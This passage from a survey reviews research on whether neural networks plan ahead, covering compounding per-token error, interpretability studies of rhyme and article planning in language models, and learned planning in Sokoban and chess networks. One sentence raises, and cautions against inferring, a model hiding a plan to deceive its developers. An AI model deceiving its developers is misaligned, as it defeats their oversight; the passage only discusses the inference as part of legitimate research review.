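With an error rate of 1%, a response of 100 tokens has a 37% chance of being correct, and one of 500 tokens has a chance below 1%. Reducing the error rate postpones the decline but doesn't prevent it:

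| Error rate per token | 100 tokens | 500 tokens | 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 95% | 61% |

Teacher forcing could make errors accumulate faster than the formula predicts. After a model makes a mistake, it has to continue from text unlike the text it was trained on, which may make another mistake more likely. Researchers who train robots to imitate people have long known about this problem. If a car trained on recordings of a human driver drifts slightly out of its lane, it reaches a position that never occurred in those recordings, and so it may drift further.

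### Whether errors are independent and irreparable

If e is the chance of an error when everything so far has been correct, the formula assumes that e stays the same for every token and every problem. Critics often object that the formula treats errors as independent, but multiplying these probabilities is valid even if errors are related.

In the path-star puzzle, the chance of error varies from step to step. With five arms, a network has an 80% chance of error at the first choice and almost none afterwards, so it succeeds about 20% of the time whether the arms have five nodes or ten. Similarly, a model that misunderstood one problem in ten from the outset and answered the rest perfectly would be right 90% of the time, however long its answers were.

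In Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, a bad plan can look like accumulated error. To make 24 from 90, 8, 20 and 50, a player can calculate 90 × 8 = 720, then 50 − 20 = 30, and finally 720 ÷ 30 = 24. Teoh and colleagues found that most of the false equations their networks wrote were the last of the three. They attribute this to badly chosen early steps. When those steps leave no correct way to reach the target, the network writes a false final equation to get there. Better arithmetic would not help such a network, because its first two equations can be correct and still leave numbers that can't make the target.

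The error rate can also be far below 1%. In Apple's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes around 310 tokens by Lawsen's estimate. A model with a 1% chance of a fatal error per token would solve it about 4% of the time.

The assumption that errors are irreparable is even less realistic. Many different responses to a question can be correct, so an unexpected word is often harmless. A model can also detect a mistake in its chain of thought and try something else before it answers. Bachmann and Nagarajan note that a program around the model could check for errors and backtrack. With an error rate of 1% per token, repairing 90% of errors would raise the chance of a correct 500-token response from 0.7% to about 61%.

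However, repairing a mistake requires telling right answers from wrong ones, which GPT-4 could not do reliably in the graph-colouring test. Some mistakes, such as sending an email to the wrong person, can't be undone.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured how errors build up when models carry out a long series of simple steps, such as looking up numbers and keeping a running total. They gave the models the plan and the facts they needed, to separate execution from planning. Larger models kept going correctly for longer, even when smaller ones also got single steps right every time. But accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when the preceding text contained their own earlier mistakes. The argument about teacher forcing predicts this effect, and larger models were no less prone to it.

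Models trained to reason before answering did not show this effect, and they could carry out much longer tasks in one go. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote long valid plans. These results are evidence against the claim that autoregressive models must fail on long outputs, but they do not show how many errors the models made and corrected while reasoning.

LeCun's formula still gives a useful requirement for tasks in which mistakes can't be undone. To have a 90% chance of issuing 1,000 irreversible commands without a mistake, an agent needs an error rate of no more than about one in 10,000 per command. The same requirement applies to a person or a conventional program, so it concerns how reliably a system executes a plan rather than whether it can make one.

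## Evidence from inside language models: rhymes, articles and future words

The arguments about training, computation and accumulated error limit what a language model could do in its hidden activations, but they don't show what a particular model does. Several research groups have therefore examined models' activations during writing, mostly on small tasks in which an early word depends on a later one, such as finishing a rhyming couplet or choosing between "a" and "an" before a noun.

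### What probes can read in the activations

Early studies only tried to read information about later text. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained probes to predict later tokens from the activations at a single position. According to Nainani and colleagues, such a probe could predict tokens four positions ahead, but only from some layers.

In ordinary text this information fades quickly. Ma and Rui had three models continue random passages from a large public text collection, and trained probes on the activations to predict later tokens. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than a guess based on how common each token is. In rhyming couplets, probes at the end of the first line predicted the last word of the second line far better, though it is also about eight tokens away.

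Such results can be hard to interpret. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) asked two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to make 60 random guesses at people's heights. Early in the list, the models' activations predicted later numbers poorly. Further on, they accounted for about 80% of the variation in a number eight tokens ahead in one model, and nearly all of it in the other. Yan and colleagues believe that a model's plan settles as the model reads more of its own output. But the models always chose their most probable token, which can make a list repetitive, and a repetitive list is easy to predict even if the model has no plan. The analysis also fitted thousands of activation values to only 69 lists, so some of the apparent accuracy could be due to chance.

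Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made a stronger claim in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*. They trained probes to predict features of a model's response, such as which animal would appear in a story, from its activations at the end of the prompt. They treated the probes' success as evidence of planning.

Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal experiment and added an intervention. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence introducing a new animal. For Llama-3 8B, probes at the end of the prompt predicted which of four common animals would appear about as well as Dong and colleagues had reported. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced the activations at that position, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If these activations had determined the animal, the model should have switched to the other one. Every model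 tested switched less than 10% of the time, and in most cases the animal stayed the same.

The intervention changed only one position, so a model could still have used activations elsewhere in the prompt to choose its animal. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge this possibility but give another reason to doubt that the models planned. In one story, "a small, curious fox" runs into a garage. Many other animals could be small and curious, so nothing in the text before "fox" points to that animal in particular.

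### A rhyme chosen at the line break

The best-known causal evidence comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, March 2025), which examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. When the researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

To find out when Claude chose "rabbit", researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder, an additional network that reproduces the output of the model's feed-forward steps using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. At the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active.

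Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the "rabbit" features at that position, and Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The middle of the line changed along with the last word. "Like a starving" sets up "rabbit" and would make no sense before "habit", so the representation of "rabbit" had influenced both the last word and the words leading up to it. This makes it a case of forward and backward planning. When the researchers inserted a representation of "green", Claude ended the line with that word, although it doesn't rhyme.

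Two active candidates are also a sign that the model represented alternatives, though not that it compared them.

Maar and colleagues point out that this evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model, which outsiders can't examine. Repeating the method on an open model requires training a cross-layer transcoder, which takes days on a high-end graphics processor even when the model is fairly small. Strong interventions can also produce effects that would never occur naturally. In Hanna and Ameisen's experiments, activating a word's features too strongly sometimes made a model write that word where it didn't fit, or write only that word.

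### Where models keep the rhyme

Maar and colleagues used a cheaper method, activation steering, on 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. The models came from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. Most were tested in two versions, a base model with only pretraining and an instruction-tuned one with further training to follow requests. To turn a rhyme with "sick" into a rhyme with "pain", the researchers did the following:

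1. They ran the model on 85 first lines that rhyme with "sick" and 85 that rhyme with "pain".
2. They averaged the activations at one position for each group, and subtracted the "sick" average from the "pain" average.
3. They gave the model a new line that rhymes with "sick", and added 1.5 times this difference at the same position.
4. They let the model write the second line and checked whether it rhymed with "pain".

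Steering at the last word of the first line worked on every model. In nearly all of them, the second line then ended with the new rhyme about as often as it normally ended with the correct one. Steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

Ma and Rui got similar results with patching, their method of swapping in activations from a line with a different rhyme. For example, they put activations from a line ending in "fear" into the same position in a version ending in "fright". In one successful case, the model continued with "and hoped that someone would appear". Replacing the activations with zeros, or with those from a sentence about the weather, almost never produced the new rhyme.

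They tested 14 models, including Llama-3.1-70B, which is larger than any in the steering study. The table gives the share of second lines that switched to the other rhyme when they patched every layer at one position:

| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

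Patching the line break had a clear effect in only one of the 14 models, Gemma-3-27B. In that model, patching the last word works in the early layers but largely stops working around layer 30, just as patching the line break starts to work. Five attention heads (units that bring in information from earlier positions) move most of the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the last word works in every layer, so these models seem to keep using the rhyme information at the word itself.

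Probes could not have revealed this difference. They also found information about the coming rhyme at the line break in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, and did clearly better there than one token later. But changing the activations at the line break had almost no effect, so these two models apparently didn't use the information.

The position matters because an intervention at the last word of the first line may only change which word the model has to rhyme with. If someone edited the first line to end in "pain" instead of "sick", the second line would change too, but that wouldn't be evidence of a plan. Patching the last word in the earliest layers is close to making this edit, because the activations there mainly represent the word itself. A successful intervention at the last word therefore shows that a model uses that word to find its rhyme, but not that it has begun to prepare the second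 line.

An effect at the line break is better evidence, but it could have another explanation. The first line ends in "-ight" and the second is meant to end the same way, so the line break might only hold a copy of the earlier sound. Maar and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that counts against this. It responds to words that rhyme with "night", and it is also active at the line break after a first line with that rhyme. It is inactive after the second line, even though that line ends with the same sound. This pattern fits a representation of the rhyme still to come, because a copy of the last sound should be active after both lines.

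Even Gemma 3 27B doesn't depend on the line break alone. When Maar and colleagues stopped later positions from attending to it, the model still rhymed well by using the last word. Blocking only the last word had a similarly small effect, but the model rhymed poorly when both were blocked. Ma and Rui also caution that their patches might exaggerate the role of the line break, since a model may respond to information inserted there without relying on it in normal use.

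### Whether the line leads up to the rhyme

A model could represent the rhyme sound it needs without choosing the earlier words of the line to prepare for it. To test whether models do prepare, Maar and colleagues had them fill in the last word of the second line without the first line as context. For example, a model that had written "And stood for years, enduring every trick" would be given that line without "trick". All 23 models filled in a word with the original rhyme more often than chance.

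Steering changed the middle of the line as well as the end. Given a first line about "a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards rhymes in "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". When the last word was removed, steered lines led back to the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines led back to their original rhyme.

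The subject of a poem could explain some of this. First lines that end in "night" are often about darkness, and a second line about darkness may well end in "light" even if the model never prepared for that sound. Steering doesn't fully remove the problem, because the averaged activations come from lines about particular subjects and may reflect some of the subject matter as well as the sound.

Hanna and Ameisen found much weaker preparation in couplets. They studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using 985 newly generated first lines. The largest model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. They traced how the larger models rhymed and found that most of the computation happened near the end of the second line. There, features that detect an approaching line ending become active and direct attention back to the end of the first line, which makes information about the rhyme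 available just before the last word.

One of their examples has the kind of flaw this process might cause. After a line ending in "stayed", Qwen-3 14B wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The correct verb form is "lay", which doesn't rhyme with "stayed". A poet who had chosen the rhyme earlier could have written a line that fit it.

Hanna and Ameisen then steered the models by changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line. Models with 8 or 14 billion parameters switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The words in the middle of the second line also changed, by more than random sampling would explain. To test whether these changes helped lead to the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the steered one, and had the steered model complete each. It produced the new rhyme about equally well for both lines, though it should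 have done better with the steered line if it had written that line to suit the rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen's result seems to contradict that of Maar and colleagues, who also tested Qwen models, but both make sense if models adapt only the last few words. Hanna and Ameisen kept the steering on, so the model had the new rhyme available whatever the line contained, and a little preparation would have made little difference. Maar and colleagues took the rhyme away, so even a slight hint in the remaining words could raise the score.

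Two other findings support this explanation. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues identified two attention heads that carry much of the information about the rhyme into the second line. These heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but usually affect the choice of words only near the end of the second line. Hanna and Ameisen also found a few couplets in which a feature for a specific word, such as "night", was active shortly before the model wrote "in the night". When they activated such features while a model was continuing a children's story, it sometimes added a suitable phrase, such as writing that a girl "saw a cat in the night" instead of having her follow the cat. Even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of attempts produced a coherent sentence that contained the word and led up to it.

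### Choosing "a" or "an" before the noun

The clearest evidence of backward planning in open models covers a much shorter distance, from an article to the word after it. Hanna and Ameisen had Claude generate 458 descriptions like "Someone who handles financial records is", corrected them where necessary, and recorded whether each model chose the right article. All the models were good at choosing "a", which is much more common in English than "an". The two smallest never chose "an". Accuracy on "an" improved with size and passed 80% only at 14 billion parameters.

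The smaller models failed even though they could work out what came next. In a second task, a sentence described some animals leaving, and the model had to say how many were left, in a phrase such as "Now there is 1". The small models always got the number right, but wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog". They could calculate the number once they reached it, but didn't use it to choose the verb before it.

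When Qwen-3 14B had to describe someone who handles financial records, features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article ("a" or "an"). Hanna and Ameisen found such features across their examples. Setting them to zero made "an" less likely where a model had correctly chosen it, and multiplying their activity by five made "an" much more likely where a model had wrongly chosen "a". Boosting the features also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so these models already had part of the mechanism. Boosting randomly selected features didn't help.

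The "accountant" feature might also raise the probability of "an" directly, without any step that determines which article the noun needs. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the noun features while holding all the other features fixed. The effect became much weaker, so most of it passes through other features, including ones that specifically promote "a" or "an".

The models also use the number in "there is 1 dog left" to choose the verb before it. Hanna and Ameisen use this to answer another possible objection, that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word and choosing the article is just starting to write it, because "is 1" is a much less natural unit. They found a similar effect in Chinese, where a number needs a measure word that suits the noun, somewhat like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". They used only ten sentences, but swapping the noun features between them changed the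 measure word as expected in about 20% of cases in the weakest model and 52% in the best. A Spanish version of the test, with "el" and "la", mostly failed, perhaps because the models are weaker in Spanish.

Maar and colleagues report that steering affects articles in all 23 of their models. For example, when they steered the models towards "heart" on a question whose answer is "an eye", the models wrote "a" more often and "an" less often. This extends the result to models with only a billion parameters, but the effect is harder to interpret. The steering vector comes from questions that the model was about to answer with "a heart", so it may promote "a" independently of the noun. Hanna and Ameisen's features identify the noun more precisely.

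Another experiment by Maar and colleagues partly deals with this problem. They asked Gemma 3 27B how many keys were left after 4 out of 7 were lost, and let it continue from "Now there". Steering towards an answer of 1 made it write "is" 93% of the time, and "1" as the number 58% of the time. When they added "is" to the prompt instead of steering, the model never wrote "1", so the steering must have changed the number as well as the verb. This was one of the best cases. Over all the test questions, steering produced the intended number at most 9% of the time.

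### Planning and improvising in the same model

Nainani and colleagues gave the line about the carrot to Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. The model replied "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes, as Claude's line did. But they found no feature that both promoted "habit" and affected the words before it. Some features represented sounds and others represented compulsion, as in "had to grab". The features promoting "habit" mattered only just before the model wrote it, so by the researchers' definition the model improvised.

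The same model did appear to plan when it wrote code. Of the first 60 problems it could solve from a collection of basic Python exercises, 13 were labelled as planning, 11 as improvisation, and 36 as neither.

In one exercise, the model had to write a function that sorts students' marks by the second item in each record. Python counts from zero, so the program has to refer to that item as 1. A feature promoting "1" was already active before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting instruction. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of adding the comma, and "1" never appeared. In another exercise, when they suppressed a feature for "2", the model replaced a correct formula containing that number with an attempt to define the function in terms of itself.

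These examples extend the evidence beyond poetry, although they are less clearly tied to planning than "rabbit" was. A "2" can mean many things in a program. A feature counts as promoting a later token if that token is among the ten it promotes most strongly, and Nainani and colleagues found cases where the other nine had nothing to do with the task. With more than 20,000 features to check for a single prediction, some could match a later token by accident. If such a feature also affected how the model understood the exercise, suppressing it would change the whole program, which would look like the removal of a plan.

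Nainani and colleagues also compared this instruction-tuned model with its base version. The base model solved all 11 of the exercises on which the tuned model had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which it had planned. In the exercise with the formula, the base model had features for both the correct "2" and a minus sign, and the minus sign led it to write a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign feature, the model wrote the correct one. They conclude that instruction tuning improves how a model selects its plans, but doesn't create the ability to plan.

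Other comparisons between base and tuned models have given mixed results. Maar and colleagues found that tuned models generally rhyme better and score higher on the study's measures of planning. In Hanna and Ameisen's tests, base models were slightly better at choosing "an", while tuned models were much better at choosing "is" before a 1.

### Why the results seem to conflict

Maar and colleagues call implicit planning a universal mechanism, and Nainani and colleagues write that planning is not universal. The studies asked different questions, as the couplet experiments show:

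| Study | Models | Where it intervened | What it looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Line break | A particular word | The whole line changed |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1B to 32B | Last word or line break | A rhyme sound | The last word worked in all, the line break mainly in two Gemma sizes |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | End of the first line | A rhyme sound | Larger models often changed rhyme, with little preparation |
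| Ma and Rui | 14 open models, up to 70B | Last word or line break | A rhyme sound | The line break worked in one model |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Any earlier position | A particular word | No plan for "habit" |

The choice between steering and patching explains very little. Ma and Rui tried both on the largest model in each family, and each method worked at the line break only in Gemma-3-27B. Steering needed far more data than patching, but it produced the new rhyme there more reliably, in 85% to 95% of cases.

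The type of goal, a sound or a specific word, makes a bigger difference. A model may settle on a sound well before it settles on a word. Maar and colleagues tried to steer two models between "night" and "light", which rhyme. This changed the probability of a given word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B, a smaller effect than steering between sounds. Nainani and colleagues look only for specific words, so their method could miss a plan for a sound.

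The carrot line blurs this distinction because hardly any common words rhyme with "grab it". A model that had selected only the sound would have few options beyond "rabbit" or "habit", whereas with "fright" dozens of words would fit. Claude's features did represent particular words, and inserting "green" shows that a single word could control the line. Still, the example may make planning for a word look more common than it is.

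Size explains some of the differences, but not why the line break matters in Gemma-3-27B and has almost no effect in Qwen3-32B or the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. Tokenisation can't fully explain this either. Gemma splits the comma and the line break into separate tokens, while Qwen and Llama combine them, but the smaller Gemma-3 models also split them and don't use the line break. Ma and Rui leave the cause open. Lindsey and colleagues didn't analyse the last word of the first line, so Claude may also have been reading the rhyme from that word.

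Allowing for these differences, the studies largely agree. Most of the open models read the required sound from the first line and adapt a few words near the end of the second. At least two Gemma models also store the sound at the line break. Claude 3.5 Haiku is the only model here in which a particular word, chosen before the line began, clearly shaped the whole line.

### How far ahead the models plan

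The "rabbit" plan covered only one line, and Claude had candidates for the last word six tokens before it wrote one. The span is shorter for articles, which come immediately before a noun or adjective. The code examples are somewhat longer but stay within a short function. None of these experiments required a model to work through several intermediate goals, as the Sussman anomaly or a long proof would.

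The mechanisms are also specific to each task. In Gemma 2 9B, the attention heads that carry a rhyme into the second line contribute little when the model answers a question. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models can plan ahead when choosing an article but do little planning when writing a couplet. They suggest that a model learns to plan only where planning reduces its training errors enough to justify the capacity it uses, so the model learns separate skills instead of one general ability. It is therefore risky to infer from a model's ability to plan rhymes that it could hide a plan to deceive its developers.

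Evidence that a model represents more than one candidate is rare, and none of these studies shows a model evaluating its candidates. "Rabbit" and "habit" were both active in Claude, and so were "2" and the minus sign in the base version of Gemma-2-2B. In both cases, suppressing the stronger candidate led the model to produce the other one, which could happen without the model estimating how well either would turn out. The base Gemma model preferred the wrong formula, which suggests that it could produce its stronger candidate without effectively checking the result.

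The models are also small by current standards, so the results are limited evidence about frontier systems. Hanna and Ameisen note that researchers have rarely traced features in open models with more than 8 billion parameters, partly because few transcoders exist for larger ones. Their results improve with model size, as do many of Maar and colleagues' measures, so larger models may well plan further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen also suspect that reinforcement learning creates more pressure to plan. A model that learns from its own text has to continue after a wrong "a", whereas teacher forcing replaces it with the correct "an".

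## Networks that learned to plan without being given a planner: Sokoban and chess

Researchers have found much more elaborate internal plans in networks that play games than in language models that write couplets. Games are easier to study because their rules are exact and a program can check whether a move was good. A plan in a board game is also plainly a series of moves on particular squares, so researchers know what to look for in the activations. The networks below have no built-in search procedure like MuZero's, so any search they do was learned in training.

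### A Sokoban network that benefits from waiting

In *An investigation of model-free planning*, DeepMind researchers trained a network to play Sokoban, where the player can push boxes but not pull them, on 10×10 grids with four boxes. The training was model-free, meaning the network was given no model of the game, and it was given no search algorithm either. It received a large reward for finishing a level, a small one for each box it pushed onto a target, and a slight penalty for every step.

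The network is recurrent, meaning it carries hidden activations from one move to the next. These activations form grids that match the board, with a set of numbers for each square. Each layer updates a square's numbers mainly from those of the square and its neighbours. In the version that later studies examined, three layers run three times before every move.

After a billion steps of training, this version solved 99% of new levels. Two networks with planning built into their design did worse. One that simulated future steps using a model of the game solved 84%, and one whose structure copied a standard planning algorithm solved 56%. When the researchers raised the number of boxes from four to seven, the recurrent network's success rate fell by only 3.5%.

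The researchers then made the network stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board stayed the same while the network kept updating its activations, and the network solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A network that only looked up a stored response to each board would not improve, because waiting provides no new information.

The network is still weaker than a dedicated search with plenty of time. A larger version of it solved 80% of the hardest levels in under 48 minutes, while a tree search guided by a small network solved 94% in 10 hours.

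### Reading and changing the plan

Bush and colleagues examined a network of the same design that played on 8×8 boards. They trained probes to predict from its activations, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". These probes did far better than probes that received only the board, so the network had computed much of the answer itself. It stored the information locally, since the activations at a square were nearly as informative as those of the whole patch around it.

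When the predictions are drawn as arrows on the board, they usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, though a route may have a gap. Bush and colleagues found that over the first few steps of a level, the routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In one level, the network laid out a direct route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one, apparently because the direct route was blocked. In another, it changed which target a box would go to. When the researchers made the network wait for five steps, the decoded plan increasingly matched the player's later moves.

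The revisions are the main evidence that this network evaluates its plans, and they come from individual examples. Bush and colleagues have stronger evidence that the plans control behaviour. They prepared 200 levels in which the player could walk to the boxes by a short route or a long one, and 200 in which the player could push a box by a short route or a long one. The network normally chose the short route. The researchers then altered its activations to mark the short route as squares the player would never use, and to point the player or the box towards the long route. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route, with the results for random alterations of similar size in brackets:

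| Where they altered the activations | Player walks the long route | Player pushes the box the long way |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 95% (34%) | 56% (32%) |
| Layer 2 | 90% (30%) | 73% (31%) |
| Layer 3 | 99% (28%) | 81% (4%) |

Bush and colleagues also compared versions of the network saved during the first 50 million steps of training. The more accurately the probes could read a version's plans, the more extra levels it solved when it had time to wait, as expected if the network uses that time to improve its plan.

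### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, explained much of the mechanism in terms of individual weights. They could read the plan without probes. The network's three layers have 96 channels in total, each holding one number per square, and 59 of them store parts of planned routes. For example, if a "right" channel is active at a square, the player will push a box to the right from there. Some channels hold moves for later, which helps when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions.

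When the researchers erased what the 59 route channels had carried over from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%.

The network builds a route as follows:

1. It activates route channels on a few squares next to each box and each target.
2. A set of weights extends these fragments one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a route tends to turn only when it can't continue.
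3. Obstacles put negative values into the channels, which stop a route from running through a wall.
4. The weights that extend a route also carry negative values back along it. This erases a route that leads to a dead end and lets another take its place.
5. Where two routes leave a square in different directions, the channels for those directions suppress each other until only the more active one remains.

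Taufeeque and colleagues tested the last step on a level where a box could reach its target by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes were active at first, but within two steps only one was still active. When they cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. The network therefore represents alternative routes and has a way of choosing between them.

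The network has also learned part of a transition function, although its training never rewarded it for predicting the next state. The weights that extend a route encode where a push moves a box, and the negative values mark impossible pushes.

Taufeeque and colleagues compare the Sokoban network's activations to estimates of value, because the network chooses the route with the stronger activation. But the activations don't reflect the reward the player loses with each step. The network usually chooses a short route because it finishes building it sooner, and the researchers could exploit this to make it choose the longer of two routes. The network therefore checks whether a route is possible and favours one it can build quickly, without calculating how much reward each would bring.

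The researchers found the same main mechanisms in four other networks they trained separately. They also used their explanation to modify a network trained on 10×10 boards, multiplying its route-extending weights by 1.4 so that it could solve a 40×40 level.

### Strong chess with no search at play time

The best chess engines search through enormous numbers of positions before each move. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind present a transformer that plays without this search. According to *Stop Regressing* (2024), which uses the same set-up, the training data contained 15 billion examples from 10 million games annotated by Stockfish, a leading search engine for chess. The transformer learned to predict Stockfish's evaluation of a move. To play, a program outside the network picks the legal move with the best predicted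 evaluation, without examining the positions that might follow.

*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that this transformer has 270 million parameters and reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games on Lichess, a chess website. Stockfish was rated 3652 in April 2026, but on a separate list for computer programs, so the difference between the two ratings is not meaningful.

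A test on 10,000 Lichess puzzles gives a better comparison. In *Stop Regressing*, the transformer did better than AlphaZero's network without search, but AlphaZero was substantially stronger with 400 search simulations per move. A version of the transformer trained on a different target closed that gap. A network can therefore match a modest amount of search on puzzles. But it does the same amount of computation in every position, whereas an engine that searches can spend longer on a difficult one.

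The high rating doesn't show whether the transformer looks ahead internally. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes the method as distilling a search-based algorithm into a network, which is consistent with an amortised policy. The network could have learned to recognise good moves from the arrangement of the pieces, or to work out some of the moves that would follow.

### Look-ahead in Leela's network

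*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the activations of Leela Chess Zero to find out which of these a chess network does. Leela is an open-source engine that combines a network with tree search, much as AlphaZero does. The researchers removed the search and studied the network alone, a 15-layer transformer that treats each square of the board as a token and assigns a probability to every legal move in one forward pass.

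Jenner and colleagues needed positions that are hard to judge at a glance, so from 900,000 Lichess puzzles they kept about 22,500 that this network solves but a smaller version doesn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. They count each player's turn as one move, so the checkmate is the third move.

If the network looks ahead, its activations at h4 should affect its decision to move the knight to g6. The researchers tested this with patching. They made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that greatly affected the network's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied activations from the altered position into the original, one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the destination square of the third move reduced the odds of the correct first move enough to lower a 50%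 probability to 13%. The strongest effect from any ordinary square would, on average, lower it only to about 37%.

Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head in layer 12 that often carries information from the destination square of the third move back to that of the first. They set just this connection to zero, one of about 1.5 million attention values in the network. In more than 10% of puzzles, the effect was large enough to lower the probability of the correct move from 50% to 18% or less. Removing all the head's other connections together had a much smaller effect.

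Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. A "rook head", for example, attends to squares a rook could reach. When the researchers blocked information from leaving the third move's destination through the heads for the matching piece, the probability of the correct move fell by a similar amount or more in 60% of the puzzles they tested. These heads seem to help work out what the piece would do after reaching that square.

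A probe on Leela's network could predict the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. The 92% figure applies to puzzles with a single best line that the network solves correctly. Many of these puzzles involve sacrifices, and the results were weaker on those that don't. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position.

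### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz (2025) extended these experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, the player's third and fourth turns, in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. Patching showed that the fifth move's destination matters in most types of puzzle, though the effect varies greatly between types. A probe recovered some information about the seventh move, but its accuracy was low, and Cruz thinks this is near the network's limit. The head in layer 12 also carries information back from the fifth move. It responds to similar patterns of moves whether they come early or late in the line, so the network seems to reuse one mechanism at different distances.

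Jenner and colleagues looked at only one line of play. Cruz collected 609 puzzles in which the network gave each of two good first moves a probability of about 50%. Patching the destination of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line. Cruz concludes that the network considers both lines.

The experiment shows that the later consequences of each line affect the choice between them, but this could happen without the network comparing the lines directly inside itself. It might score each line separately and compare the scores only at the output, where probabilities must add up to one, so anything that makes one first move look worse raises the probability of the other. This would still be a simple form of search.

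### Finding the right move and playing another

A network can also look ahead correctly and still choose a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, converted the activations at each layer of Leela's network into move probabilities, as if the later layers had added nothing. In thousands of puzzles, an earlier layer favoured the winning move but the final output favoured a different one. The researchers call these forgotten puzzles, and nearly half of those they studied lead to checkmate.

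They repeated the earlier experiments on 8,648 forgotten puzzles and found that the look-ahead was working. Probes could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, and cutting the connection in layer 12 still reduced the probability of the correct move. The network has a separate output that predicts who will win. In 97% of these puzzles, this output gave the player better chances after the correct move than after the move the network chose.

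Most of the solutions involve a sacrifice, but the network usually chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues found that the network's last layers shift towards safe play, which is sensible in most games. When they changed the activations in layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, although it failed some puzzles it had previously solved.

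### Stored answers or search in the layers

Leela's network learned from searches by an earlier version of the engine, much as MuZero's policy network learns from MuZero's own searches. In that sense, both Leela's network and Ruoss and colleagues' transformer are amortised policies. But this only describes where the training targets came from. A network trained this way might have memorised typical patterns, such as common sacrifices, or it might have learned to calculate ahead.

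A network that only recognised good first moves would not need information about the third. But a network could recognise a familiar pattern together with its follow-up, as an experienced player who spots a standard mating attack remembers both the sacrifice and the checkmate. Cruz acknowledges that the evidence cannot distinguish real planning from sophisticated pattern matching of this kind.

One way to tell search from a stored answer is to give the network more computation, since only search should improve with the extra time. The Sokoban network does improve. Researchers can't run this test on a single forward pass of Leela's network, which always ends after 15 layers. Move probabilities taken from later layers do lead to stronger play, but each layer has its own weights, so this isn't the same as giving one procedure more time.

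Unusual positions are another test, because a network that relies on stored answers should fail on positions unlike any in its training data. Bush and colleagues give examples in which the Sokoban network adapted its plan to extra boxes and to walls that appeared or disappeared partway through a level. For chess, Cruz suggests slightly changing the rules, and *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) applies similar tests to a transformer that learned from Stockfish.

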